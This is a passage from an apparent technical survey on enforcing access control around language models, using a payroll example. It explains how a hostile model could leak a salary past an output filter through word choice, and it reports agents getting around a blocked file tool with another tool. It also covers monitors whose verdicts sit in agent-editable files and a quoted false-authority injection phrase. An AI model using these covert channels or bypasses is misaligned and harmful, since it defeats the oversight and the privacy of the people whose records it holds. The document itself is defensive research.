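A hostile engine cannot relabel a secret row as unclassified or alter a salary without the filter detecting it, because the checksum would no longer match. The filter is much smaller than an engine, and the company needs only one copy of the data. However, Kang and colleagues noted that computing the checksums takes considerable processing.

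The seals show that each row is genuine, but not why the engine returned it. Suppose the payroll company has 1,024 employees, all of whom may read the staff directory, and one asks for the name of a colleague who could cover the reception desk. A hostile engine can return any of the 1,024 rows. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, its choice carries 10 bits to anyone who knows how the rows are numbered.

Two such answers carry 20 bits, enough to convey any whole-number salary below 1,048,576. If Priya earns 64,000, the engine divides 64,000 by 1,024 and gets 62, with a remainder of 512. It returns row 62 for one question and row 512 for the next. The employee multiplies 62 by 1,024 and adds 512 to get Priya's exact salary. The filter passes both rows because they are genuine and correctly labelled, and he is allowed to see them.

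The engine could also leak the same salary in one answer through the order of the rows. Ten permitted names can be listed in 3,628,800 different orders, enough to encode the salary. The filter could prevent this by sorting every list alphabetically, but the engine could still leak information through its choice of names.

To stop this, the filter would have to check that the engine chose the right rows. Hartson (1978), in *Secure Database Management Study*, examined the general idea of having a small trusted kernel check the results of untrusted software. He thought it reasonable in some cases, but warned that checking a result can require knowing how the software obtained it. The checker may then have to reproduce the process, which would make it about as large as the software it was meant to keep out of the TCB.

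### Commutative filters

An honest engine behind an integrity lock can also reveal secrets if users ask the right questions. Garuba gives an example with four hospital departments:

| Department | Staff | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 40 | Secret |
| Obstetrics | 83 | Top secret |
| Laboratory | 45 | Secret |
| Geriatrics | 32 | Secret |

A user cleared for secret asks the engine to return 1 if any department has more than 50 staff, and 0 otherwise. The engine finds Obstetrics and returns 1. The answer does not carry a top-secret label, so the filter passes it, and the user learns that a department he cannot see has more than 50 staff. He could work out the exact number from an average. The average for all four departments, including Obstetrics, is 50. If he knows that there are four departments, he can multiply 50 by four and subtract the 117 staff in the three he can see to get 83.

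In *Commutative Filters for Reducing Inference Threats in Multilevel Database Systems* (1985), Dorothy Denning proposed a remedy for this kind of inference. Let D be the database, F the filter that removes what a user may not see, and Q the user's query. The integrity lock computes F(Q(D)), because the engine answers the query before the filter acts. Denning required the result to be equivalent to Q(F(D)), the answer the user would get if the engine searched only the data they may see.

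Only some operations pass this test. Suppose each row carries one label and the query selects departments with fewer than 42 staff. The system returns Records and Geriatrics whether it selects or filters first, but an average gives 50 in one order and 39 in the other. The engine can therefore select the rows, but the average must be calculated after the filter has removed the hidden ones. Denning's technique let the engine handle selections, some projections (which keep only certain columns), subqueries and query optimisation.

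The technique assumes that the engine computes Q. A hostile engine can instead return the directory rows that encode Priya's salary. Denning stated that commutative filters do not solve this problem, which she called Trojan Horse leakage. Kang and colleagues concluded that the integrity lock could not be used for a B3 or A1 system.

Her equation also suggests a design that does stop a hostile engine, in which the operator applies F first and gives the engine only F(D). Suppose two databases, D and D′, differ only in Priya's salary, which the user may not see. Then F(D) = F(D′), so the engine receives the same input either way and can return nothing that depends on her salary, whatever program Q really is. This works only if the engine has no other source of secret data, such as notes from an earlier session. Limiting what an untrusted component may read protects secrets more reliably than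 filtering its output. SINTRA limits reading by storing F(D) on a separate computer for each level, and Wormington and Giesler's hardware filter does so by sitting between the engine and the data.

### Secrecy without integrity

Limiting what the engine reads does not ensure that its answers or changes are correct. Suppose a payroll officer enters a new bank account for Priya, and a hostile engine at the highest level stores an attacker's account number instead. The operating system allows the change because the officer is authorized to change bank details and the engine is writing at its own level. Priya's salary then goes to the attacker, even though no information has flowed to a lower level.

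Irvine and Levin's *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems* describes this problem as a general limit of systems, such as SeaView, that combine highly assured enforcement of label rules with ordinary commercial applications. Such a system can protect secrets as well as its enforcement mechanism can, because that mechanism prevents every other component from moving data to a lower level. For integrity, the paper assumes that a component makes correct changes only up to its own level of assurance. Once the mechanism allows a component to modify an object, it cannot ensure that the component makes the change the user wanted.

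In their more conservative version, data that passes through several parts can have no more integrity than the weakest part. If the levels form a simple ranking, the limit for a path p is

integrity(p) = the minimum of integrity(c) over all parts c on p.

The limit for the whole system is the highest value among the paths to or from its users. A payroll record might pass through a highly assured operating system, a low-assurance engine and a low-assurance screen program. The officer can rely on the record only at the low level, even if someone checked it carefully before storing it. Replacing the screen program with a highly assured one would not help, because the record would still pass through the engine.

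A commercial engine may store every bank account correctly for years, but this limit means an operator isn't entitled to assume that it will. Irvine and Levin considered the objection that vendors have a strong interest in selling products that don't corrupt data. They replied that security engineers reject this argument for secrecy, where they demand highly assured enforcement, and should reject it for integrity too. They also pointed out that versions of Microsoft Excel contained a hidden flight simulator, which was harmless but showed that developers could put undocumented functions into a widely used product.

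An operator can exceed the limit if untrusted parts carry the data but cannot alter it unnoticed. Irvine and Levin give the example of two highly assured programs that encrypt their messages to each other to protect them from the network in between. The integrity lock similarly protects individual rows, though it is the weakest of the three designs at keeping data secret. If the engine changes Priya's account number in storage, the seal no longer matches. The seal alone would not reveal that the engine had omitted a row or returned an old one, such as a genuine record of an account she has since closed.

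### A language model behind an output filter

A payroll assistant that reads every record and sends its answers through a filter resembles the engine behind an integrity lock. The assistant can read Priya's salary and choose among the answers the filter allows. The argument about leakage does not depend on how the component works internally, so it also applies to a hostile model.

A model's answers are harder to check than an engine's, because the filter can compare stored rows with their seals, but no seal made in advance can cover the new sentences a model writes. The model can also signal through its wording, for example by choosing between "Certainly" and "Of course". If a reply about holiday balances has ten sentences, and the model can word each one in four acceptable ways, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible replies. One reply can therefore carry as much information as the engine's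 two directory rows. This is an upper limit that assumes perfect encoding. A real model might make mistakes, though a simpler code or repeated questions would allow for some of them.

A language model may also be easier to subvert than a database engine. To use an engine in this way, an attacker had to get malicious code into it, whereas prompt injection may be enough to subvert a model.

The company could make the filter much stricter by allowing only "yes" or "no", so that the content of each answer carries at most one bit. But 17 answers can still convey any salary below 131,072, so the company would also have to limit how many questions someone may ask. An assistant this restricted could not do most of the work the company wanted a language model for.

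Another check, based on Denning's condition, would be to run the model once with all the records and once with only those the requester may read, and release the answer if both runs agree. But if the second answer is good enough to check the first against, the company can send the second and skip the first run. Comparing the answers would also be difficult, because a model can word the same answer differently each time.

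It is therefore safer to give each session only the records that its requester may read. This is easier with a language model than it was with a database engine. The company can use the same model for everyone, and it needs no separate copy of the data for each label because the database can select the permitted records for each request. However, a model trained on payroll records may have retained some of them, so the company should treat the model itself as data with the highest label of those records. Limiting the records also leaves some useful questions unanswered. If an employee asks whether she earns less than her team's average, the answer depends on her colleagues' salaries, so something she does not control has to read them and decide what to release.

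Irvine and Levin's limit applies to the assistant too. If the model copies a bank account number from the database into its answer, a payroll officer can rely on that number only as much as she can rely on the model. The company can avoid this by having the model return only a reference to the record and having a small conventional program fetch and display the number. The officer would then see a number that is in the database, but a hostile model could still choose the wrong person's record.

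## Can a language model meet the requirements for a trusted component?

A reference monitor must mediate every access, resist tampering and be simple enough for people to analyse completely. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that a list of rules in a prompt has none of these properties. Later text can make a model stop following the rules, and the model may also miss a rule in a long input. An operator who relies on such a list is using an untrusted component as its own reference monitor.

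The payroll company could rely on a model in two ways. It could instruct the assistant in its prompt never to reveal a colleague's salary. Or it could use a separate model as a gate, so that a small program fetches a record only if that model allows it. The argument against trusting a model has one premise for each property a trusted component needs, and using a gate addresses part of that argument.

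### Does every access pass through the model?

A rule in a prompt can affect only what passes through the model, so it does nothing to protect an exposed backup. Even for requests that reach the model, the rule is weaker than a permission check in code. A database checks permissions on every query because its code has no way to reach the data without doing so. A model computes its reply from its whole input, including the rule, and nothing guarantees that the rule will affect the reply.

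This premise holds for the assistant, but the gate can meet the requirement because the program around it can keep every record in the database until the model has replied. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a conventional monitor, ARM, in the same position. In the deployment that the paper assumes, ARM is the only proxy between a model and the server that runs its tools, so every tool call has to pass through it. An operator could put a model in ARM's place.

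Conventional checks can lack complete mediation too. The theorems in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cover systems with an untrusted model only if the surrounding software satisfies seven assumptions, including complete mediation. The monitor must also allow a read before untrusted text reaches the model, a new session must clear everything the model retained from such text, and attackers must not be able to write to sources the system trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, for example, is not a trusted source.

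### Can a requester's text tamper with the decision?

A conventional monitor can inspect a message without the message's contents changing how the inspection works. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) contrasts an operating-system kernel with a language model that passes messages between apps. The kernel compares a message's type, fields and permissions with a fixed policy, and nothing in the message can alter the kernel's control flow. The model has to read the message to judge it, so the text becomes part of the input that determines the verdict. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness, because it must read the text too.

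Such text can amount to tampering, and not just persuasion, even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged, because only some text should change the model's decision. A statement that the requester became Priya's manager on Monday should change the decision once confirmed, but a statement that the salary rule no longer applies should not. The model receives both statements in the same stream of tokens and has only its training to tell them apart.

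The company can avoid the problem by giving the gate only fields that other components have verified, such as the requester's staff number, the record she wants and the name of its owner's manager. The gate would then read nothing that requesters had written. However, a short conventional program could apply the rule to the same fields. The model is useful only if the policy needs interpretation, for example if managers may see "what they need for a pay review".

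### Can anyone analyse the model completely?

Nobody can currently analyse a network of billions of weights completely. Real software can meet the requirement of complete analysis. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel.

The seL4 proof compares code with a specification. A model that interprets a written policy has no such specification, so its size is only part of the difficulty. Better tools for inspecting networks might show how a model reached a verdict, but someone would still have to define which verdicts are correct. If the access rule is precise enough to define them, ordinary code can enforce it. ARM runs each tool call through four deterministic layers, which engineers can analyse and test separately. Testing a model gives an error rate only for the tested requests, which is weaker evidence when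 an attacker can choose others.

### Experiments on coding agents

Li and colleagues applied the three properties to coding agents, which read and write files, run commands and start other programs on a developer's computer. They argue that these agents already do the work of an operating system but lack its protections. They searched agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Eleven mechanisms had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way, 14 had one that behaved differently, and 65 had none. For the other 26, the function existed, but its protection depended on the model's compliance or on a check that another route bypassed.

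They also graded common defences against the three properties, including these:

| Defence | Hard to bypass? | Tamper-proof? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
| Code that intercepts tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

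Li and colleagues concluded that the reference monitor cannot be implemented in the prompt. Their grades add little evidence for this, because their method treated prompt instructions as failing all three properties from the start. Their thirteen experiments are more informative. They tested 25 of the mechanisms on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI to see whether code enforced each boundary or whether the boundary depended only on the model's compliance.

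In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, so any refusal had to come from the surrounding software. In others, a real model chose the actions, usually five times per test. All three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. Sixteen mechanisms behaved as the earlier analysis had predicted, and seven results refined it. Two mechanisms that had seemed to be missing existed in a weak form.

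The access checks were built into individual tools and did not cover the agent as a whole. In the most permissive mode, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but another Gemini CLI tool could make the same change. The real model made the change in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Checks on network addresses had a similar gap. Helper agents inherited their parent's permissions in all 45 runs. None of the products verified where saved records came from when resuming a session.

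Some boundaries held. In its stricter modes, Codex CLI used a sandbox that the operating system's kernel enforced, and Claude Code asked for the user's approval. Two of the three products prevented a helper agent from disguising its report as another sender's. The model also made up for some missing checks. It preserved another program's edits to a shared file in all 99 valid runs, although only one product's editing tool checked for such edits. But good behaviour in one test did not guarantee it in another. The agents accepted false times from one source in all 15 runs, although false dates from a different source changed no decision in 30 runs.

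Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a model to approve or refuse the agent's actions, much like the payroll gate. When this monitor returned no usable reply, both products blocked the action in all ten tests. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. However, both monitors read text that the agent controlled, and Codex CLI kept its monitor's verdict in a file that the agent could change. Li and colleagues did not try to make either monitor approve a harmful action, so the tests are evidence that the products handle errors safely, but not evidence of tamper resistance.

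The samples were so small that five identical results in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent. The experiments also covered only one model, running unattended, and did not measure how often attacks succeed. They do show that moving a check out of the model is not enough if the check covers only one route to the data. The payroll company would have to fix that gap in ordinary code, not by trusting the model.

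### Judging content and checking actions

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines what any guard could achieve, whether it is a language model or a conventional program. The paper defines a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. An exact guard blocks everything in B and passes everything else. The paper assumes that the model behind the guard could produce any finite string of text. An exact guard then exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every string whether it belongs to B.

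If an algorithm decides B, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard gives the right answer on every string the model could produce. The model could produce any string, so the guard is an algorithm that decides B.

If B is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, but no exact guard exists. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

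An algorithm can always decide whether a text contains a phrase from a finite list, but a policy that forbids programs for what they do when they run is undecidable unless it limits which programs it covers. Suppose a program simulates a second program and deletes a file only if the second program stops. To predict the deletion, a guard would have to predict whether the second program stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve for every program.

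A monitor that checks actions as they happen does not need to make this prediction. The operator lists the forbidden actions, and the monitor stops the program before it performs one. Amer and colleagues showed that such a monitor is exact if it has complete mediation, meaning that it observes every action and can stop each one.

The payroll company can treat "no employee may read a colleague's bank details" as a rule about actions, because the database can refuse each attempt. But "never write a reply from which an employee could work out a colleague's salary" is a rule about content, so a monitor would have to judge the reply before delivering it, and the limits on guards would apply again.

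Whether this second rule is decidable depends on how the company specifies it, and the theorem does not establish that it is undecidable. A search for salary figures is decidable but would miss other ways of conveying the number. Amer and colleagues prove a result about text that leads its reader to a harmful action, but the result applies only to an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

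Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, used similar mathematics to argue more broadly that fixed permissions cannot govern agents, because no algorithm can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt an action outside those permissions. But a permission check can refuse an attempt without predicting it. Their stronger point is that a list of allowed actions does not distinguish between good and bad purposes. An agent that may read email could use this permission to summarise a meeting or to look for password-reset links.

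The decidability results also have limits in practice. Real models have a maximum output length, so the set of possible forbidden outputs is finite and an exact guard exists in principle, but for an undecidable policy no general method can build that guard from the length limit. The theorem also sets no minimum for a guard's average error, because a guard could store the right verdict for each output in a finite set that covers nearly all of a model's ordinary outputs, and block everything else.

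A guard with a low average error may still be inadequate if an attacker chooses the requests. Suppose a fraction α of requests come from an attacker, each of these gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least ασλ. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success causes a loss of 100,000, the average loss is at least 5 per request, however well the guard handles ordinary requests.

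These results are a reason to write access rules about actions rather than content where possible. They apply to conventional guards as much as to language models, so they don't justify preferring either one for judging content. They also don't rule out a proof about one particular model, just as the halting problem did not prevent researchers from verifying seL4.

### Large kernels and cleared people

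Organisations already trust software that nobody has proved correct. Common operating systems have millions of lines of code, and one fault in the kernel may expose every file. The US government's criteria allowed for this by applying the "small enough" requirement less strictly below class B3. An operator that can accept a large kernel on weaker evidence than a complete analysis can perhaps accept a model on the same terms.

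This reply relaxes the third property but does not address tampering. Even for classes below B2, whose requirements do not explicitly mention the reference monitor, the National Computer Security Center required developers to identify the policy, subjects and objects. Developers also had to provide evidence that the mechanism worked as its high-level description stated, and demonstrate that the trusted computing base (TCB) was isolated. The payroll company could write down the policy, subjects and objects for its gate model, but it could not demonstrate isolation while requesters write part of the model's input.

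Organisations also trust people, and nobody can analyse a person completely either. A payroll officer who answers the phone can see every salary and decides what each caller may hear. Callers can deceive her, and she can make mistakes. If the company accepts that risk, it might accept a model that makes fewer mistakes.

Shkolnikov explains how organisations get dependable work from unreliable people. People follow an order because of its source in the chain of command, whatever its wording, and the organisation judges how far to trust each person. If the payroll officer finds a note on her desk asking for everyone's salary, she can find out who wrote it before acting. A model cannot reliably tell such a note from its real instructions. Wording that misleads a model may also work on every copy of it, whereas deceiving one officer does not deceive her colleagues.

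The comparison with people is a good reason not to require complete analysis of the model, since vetting, supervision and limited access can partly replace it. The comparison does not show that the model resists tampering. It also does not show that the model provides complete mediation, because a clearance allows a person to read secrets but does not make her the mechanism that checks everyone else's access.

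Shkolnikov's own design enforces the chain of command in code. A conventional monitor labels each input by the channel it arrived through, and uses only trusted inputs to choose the model's task and authorise external actions. Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text cannot influence either decision, assuming that the monitor and the channel labels are sound. The proof does not cover the model's written answers. In tests with Gemma 4 26B, cleaning and labelling the inputs raised the share of attacks that the system withstood from 27 to 94 per cent. The system withstood 87 per cent of attacks that adapted to the defence.

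### Training against injected instructions

Developers have become better at training models to ignore instructions in documents. This training makes a model's decisions harder to tamper with, but only to a measured degree. It does not make the model easier to analyse, and complete mediation still depends on the software around the model.

Repeated attempts make the remaining errors more serious. In *TrustJev*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on authorisation cases with 32 attacks each. The strongest existing model in this test, a version of the open model Kev with further training on the task, answered all 32 correctly in 80.98 per cent of cases. Their own model, TrustJev, did so in 95.77 per cent. With a single attack per case, the gap between the two was only 2.18 percentage points.

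### Keeping outside evidence away from the policy scores

TrustJev differs from a model with ordinary training because part of its computation never reads outside text. It chooses from a list of options that the application supplies. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a company approves refunds of service fees up to $5 and sends larger requests for manual review. The model has to read the customer's email to find the amount, but an instruction in the email to approve a $200 refund should have no effect. TrustJev handles such a decision in four steps:

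1. It computes a policy score aₖ for each option k from the policy and the list of options. Limits on what each part of the network can read keep the email out of this calculation at every layer.
2. It uses the same trusted inputs to compute a budget β, the most by which evidence may raise or lower any score.
3. It reads the email and computes a correction rₖ for each option, which always lies between −β and β.
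4. It adds the policy score and the correction, zₖ = aₖ + rₖ, and normally chooses the option with the highest total.

Let m be the difference between the highest policy score and the second highest. Evidence can lower the highest score by at most β and raise any other score by at most β. If m is greater than 2β, no text in the evidence can change the choice.

Suppose the payroll gate gives "refuse" a policy score of 6 and "allow" a score of 1. With a budget of 2, "refuse" cannot fall below 4 and "allow" cannot rise above 3, so the gate refuses whatever the requester writes. With a budget of 3, "refuse" could fall to 3 and "allow" could rise to 4, so the requester's text could reverse the decision.

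A model that ignored all evidence would also resist injection, but it would be useless for refunds. Xu and colleagues therefore trained TrustJev on several versions of the same case. Some versions added an instruction that should not affect the answer, while others included a different fact or an authorised policy change that should. They also trained the model to give one option a much higher policy score when the policy settled the question, and to give the options nearly equal policy scores when the answer depended on facts.

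They compared a version of TrustJev with 0.6 billion parameters against 14 alternatives on three sets of tests: authentication cases from an online game, tasks with conflicting instructions, and authorisation cases whose correct answers came from executable rules. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on ordinary inputs and on attacks. TrustJev scored 90.11, 99.44 and 99.46 per cent, which was 0.57 to 1.05 points above the best alternative in each set. When they let the policy scores depend on the evidence, the result on the authorisation cases fell to 95.18 per cent, so keeping the two separate appears to help.

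TrustJev still answered wrongly in about one in nine attacks on the authentication cases, and a rival called DRIP resisted slightly more. Xu and colleagues also caution that resisting a fixed set of attacks does not show that a model can resist an attacker who adapts to its responses. They tested only one size of model, with two or three options per decision.

The mathematical guarantee covered every authorisation case that the policy alone could settle, and TrustJev chose correctly in all of them. The guarantee covered none of the cases that depended on outside evidence. TrustJev also resisted about 99 per cent of the attacks in those cases, but that rate was measured rather than guaranteed.

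An access-control system could extend the guarantee by getting more of its facts from trusted components. If the login service identifies the requester and the database supplies the reporting line, the operator can place both facts beside the policy, where the requester's text cannot affect them. This would not work if the decisive fact were in an email, such as whether an employee really asked for a new bank account.

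TrustJev therefore provides tamper resistance for decisions where the policy score's lead exceeds 2β, as long as attackers cannot write to the policy or the options. The operator still has to ensure that every access goes through the model. Complete analysis of the model is also still not possible, because the guarantee is only that evidence cannot overturn the option with the highest policy score. It would hold even if training had led the model to give the wrong option the highest score.

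## How reliably do models enforce access rules they are given?

Language models often make mistakes when enforcing access rules, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Further training and direct changes to a model's internal calculations reduce these errors, but attacks expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

A wrong permit lets through a request that the policy forbids, and a wrong refusal blocks one that it allows. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these two errors. If one request in 100 to the payroll assistant is improper, a model that allows every request is 99 per cent accurate even though it blocks none of the improper ones.

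### Database questions under role rules

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested models on two public collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD. They gave every database four roles. The first could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns, and the fourth little beyond a few harmless tables. A conventional program marked each question as permitted or forbidden by checking whether the role could read every table and column needed for the answer. This produced about 55,000 cases.

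In the simplest set-up, a model received the question and the role's permissions, and either wrote a database query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query and GPT-4o-mini checked it against the permissions. Klisura and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, training them further on examples from Spider with the correct decision for each role.

The table gives error rates for prompts without worked examples, calculated from the published recall and precision. The first figure in each pair is the share of forbidden questions that the system allowed. The second is the share of its refusals that were wrong.

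| Who decides | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, in one step | 29% / 9% | 24% / 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion parameters), in one step | 8% / 24% | 6% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, in one step | 42% / 7% | 17% / 49% |
| Mistral 7B, in one step | 44% / 36% | 39% / 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini, checking its own query | 14% / 11% | 5% / 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini, checking Mistral 7B's query | 16% / 9% | 13% / 23% |
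| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8% / 16% | 25% / 43% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 7% / 6% | 19% / 44% |

A separate check usually helped, but part of the improvement for Mistral 7B came from giving the decision to another model. When Mistral 7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, it allowed only 5 per cent of the forbidden questions, but 48 per cent of its refusals were wrong. Fine-tuning worked well on Spider, but the fine-tuned models made many more errors on BIRD, whose databases were not in their training data.

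Small changes to the prompt also affected reliability. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4o-mini's wrong permits on BIRD from 5 to 38 per cent when it checked its own queries. Longer policies made every set-up less reliable. The same checker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.90 for policies averaging 2,700 characters to 0.69 for those averaging 22,700. Klisura and colleagues report that wrong permits rose from 5.5 to 33 per cent, but the recall they give for long policies implies a rate of only 2.6 per cent, so the increase is uncertain.

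In one example, a user allowed to see employee and department names, but not salaries, asked for average salaries. The model working in one step wrote the query anyway, while the checker detected the salary column and refused. Mistral 7B sometimes replied "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. In large databases, models also invented column names, such as "user_revenue" for "customer_income", so the name in the query didn't match the one in the policy.

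Klisura and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on another set of workplace requests, OrgAccess, where the right answer could be full access, partial access or refusal. When the model worked in one step, it scored zero at identifying which medium and hard requests deserved full access. Adding a second step raised the scores to only 0.09 out of 1 on medium requests and 0.08 on hard ones. Such a model already grants so little useful access that making it stricter to prevent wrong permits would not reduce that access much further.

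These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. However, Klisura and colleagues wrote the permissions for Spider and BIRD as commands for PostgreSQL, a widely used database engine that can enforce those permissions itself.

### Rules learned from examples

A model can also learn a policy from past decisions. In *LLMAC*, Zisad (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to decide requests in a course-management system with seven rules. One rule let a teacher grade homework only after at least two people had reviewed it. A program generated 10,000 requests and calculated the right decision for each, and Zisad trained the model on a tenth of them.

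The fine-tuned model was right in 98.5 per cent of test cases, compared with 14.5 to 58.5 per cent for three standard access-control designs. But the correct answers came from a program, which would score 100 per cent by definition. The standard designs failed mainly on rules that depend on the state of the work, such as the number of reviews, which ordinary code can count.

In the breakdown by action, the model made errors only on requests to replace homework, getting 7.9 per cent of them wrong. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would not know that the model enforced one rule much less reliably than the others.

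LLMAC also explains each decision in words, which Zisad considers useful for audits. Some explanations only restate the rule. In one case, the model refused a submission because the homework was "already submitted or user not the author". An administrator would not know from this which condition had failed, whereas a conventional check could record which one. Zisad left prompt injection to future work.

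### Deciding what an owner would want

A model may be more useful where nobody has written an exact rule. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) studied phone apps that ask for access to things such as contacts, photos or location. The phone's owner is the operator and each app is a requester. The study collected 14,682 decisions from 307 owners, along with a short statement about privacy from each, and compared the decisions with those of six models.

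Without the privacy statements, the models agreed with the majority of owners on 75 to 86 per cent of the tasks. They all allowed the six requests that an app needed to do something the owner had asked for. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six requests that the researchers considered clearly unnecessary, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Some models accepted a plausible excuse, such as that a booking app needs the owner's location because it offers a location-based service.

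Individual owners were harder to predict. With the owner's statement, GPT-4o matched that owner's decisions 70 per cent of the time, up from 66 per cent without it. It allowed something the owner had refused in 10.4 per cent of all decisions, down from 16.4 per cent. Owners refused about 56 per cent of requests, so even the personalised model allowed nearly one in five of the requests they refused. Its agreement with individual owners ranged from 22 to 100 per cent.

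Some of these disagreements were not the model's mistakes. Groschupp and colleagues showed owners 611 cases in which GPT-4o's decision to allow or refuse access had differed from theirs, along with the model's reasons. Owners accepted the model's decision in 49 per cent of these cases. They accepted about 60 per cent of the decisions that were stricter than their own and 27 per cent of those that were more permissive.

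A phone owner may therefore be better off with a model than with her own hurried decisions. The study gives weaker support for using a model in the payroll company, where an employee cannot consent to disclosing someone else's salary. It also assumed that apps would not try to manipulate the model.

Asking a person whenever the model is unsure is a useful safeguard only if the model tends to be less confident when fewer owners agree with it. GPT-4o's confidence had a correlation of 0.51 with how many owners agreed with it. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was −0.02, so its confidence would not have helped in choosing which cases to refer to a person.

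*CI-Work* (2026) tested similar judgement in office tasks, where an agent has to pass on the information a colleague needs and leave out sensitive details. Violation rates across nine models ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok 3. The payroll assistant would face this problem if it wrote a manager's briefing from a file that also contained bank details.

The newest model named in these results is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the error rates of models released in 2026.

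### Access rules during an agent's work

Agents have to apply access rules while doing another task. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, showed three models a list of tools and instructed them not to use some of them. In adversarial scenarios, the models chose a forbidden tool 48 to 68 per cent of the time. False claims of authority, such as "I'm the CFO, override the access controls", worked best, succeeding up to 96 per cent of the time.

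Listing the allowed tools explicitly in the prompt reduced violations to between 4 and 37 per cent, depending on the model. Uppala found no reliable relationship between a model's general capability and its compliance, so an operator cannot assume that a more capable model will follow access rules better. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) similarly found that, when agents already held private information and had to keep it from a particular tool, explicit policy wording reduced disclosures but did not prevent them consistently across models.

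An agent may also fail to find out who is asking. One experiment in *EAIR* (2026) covered ten models in 90 episodes about personnel, finance and security. A specialist agent received a request from another agent, with no information about the original requester's rights. The specialist had a tool that could read protected fields, and it could ask a separate service what the requester was entitled to see.

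Specialists used the service in only six episodes, each time after they had read the protected data, and none used the reply to limit what it disclosed. The experiment deliberately favoured disclosure, for example by telling the specialist to trust the other agent, so it does not measure how often such disclosure happens in practice. But a payroll assistant that accepts requests from a scheduling agent could face the same conditions if its designer forgot to pass on the requester's identity.

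### Permissions built into the model

Developers can also train a model to respond differently to each role. Whether this makes the model a trusted component depends on who selects the permission and what the model could disclose if it ignored that selection.

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models for imaginary companies with 20 roles. Ordinary code put the requester's role before each question. The model then had to decide whether that role was high enough, either by giving a verdict or by answering or refusing directly.

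Averaged over different organisations and training runs, six language models trained to give verdicts wrongly allowed 20 to 34 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly refused 2 to 12 per cent of permitted ones. Models trained to answer directly did worse, wrongly allowing 24 to 50 per cent of forbidden requests. The rates also varied widely. On the synthetic company data, the best verdict model wrongly allowed 25 per cent of forbidden requests, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

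The verdict models rejected almost every request from a role that did not exist in the company. But they allowed 20 to 34 per cent of requests from real roles that lacked the necessary permission. An employee's request for a colleague's pay would fall into this group. The models also allowed about half or more of the requests with malformed role names, such as "1..2" for "1.2", although the code that supplies the role could reject these names before they reach the model.

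Almheiri and colleagues also put false claims of authority before some forbidden questions. A verdict model based on Llama 3.2 3B resisted 70 per cent of these attempts, and 87 per cent after training on similar ones. Trusted code put the requester's role in front of the question, but the requester's text could still make the model ignore it.

This model is what database builders called a trusted subject, because it serves every role and the operator relies on it to keep information meant for one role from reaching another. It stays in the trusted computing base (TCB) even when it is given the correct role, because a hostile model could ignore the role.

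Separate adapters can avoid this dependence. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman et al., 2025) divides data into domains, which are groups of records that require the same credentials, and fine-tunes an adapter for each domain. A related method, AdapterSwap, keeps an adapter for each access level and combines the appropriate ones for each request.

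Suppose ordinary code loads the finance adapter only for finance staff, and neither the base model nor any other adapter was trained on finance data. Then even a hostile model serving a warehouse worker has no finance data to disclose. The operator trusts the code that chooses the adapter and the process that kept the training data separate, but doesn't rely on the model to refuse requests. Database builders take the same approach when they limit what an untrusted engine can read.

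The guarantee no longer holds if the model can load adapters itself or keeps notes from one requester to the next. Separation also requires much more training when permissions are narrow. The payroll company would need an adapter for each employee's record and would have to retrain it whenever that employee's salary changed. Adapters are better suited to large bodies of knowledge that many people share, such as the finance department's manuals.

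### Steering a model's activations

Two methods from 2026 change a model's calculations while it answers. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Steering alters these numbers to make some answers more likely.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produced different groups of activations under different permissions. Their method works as follows:

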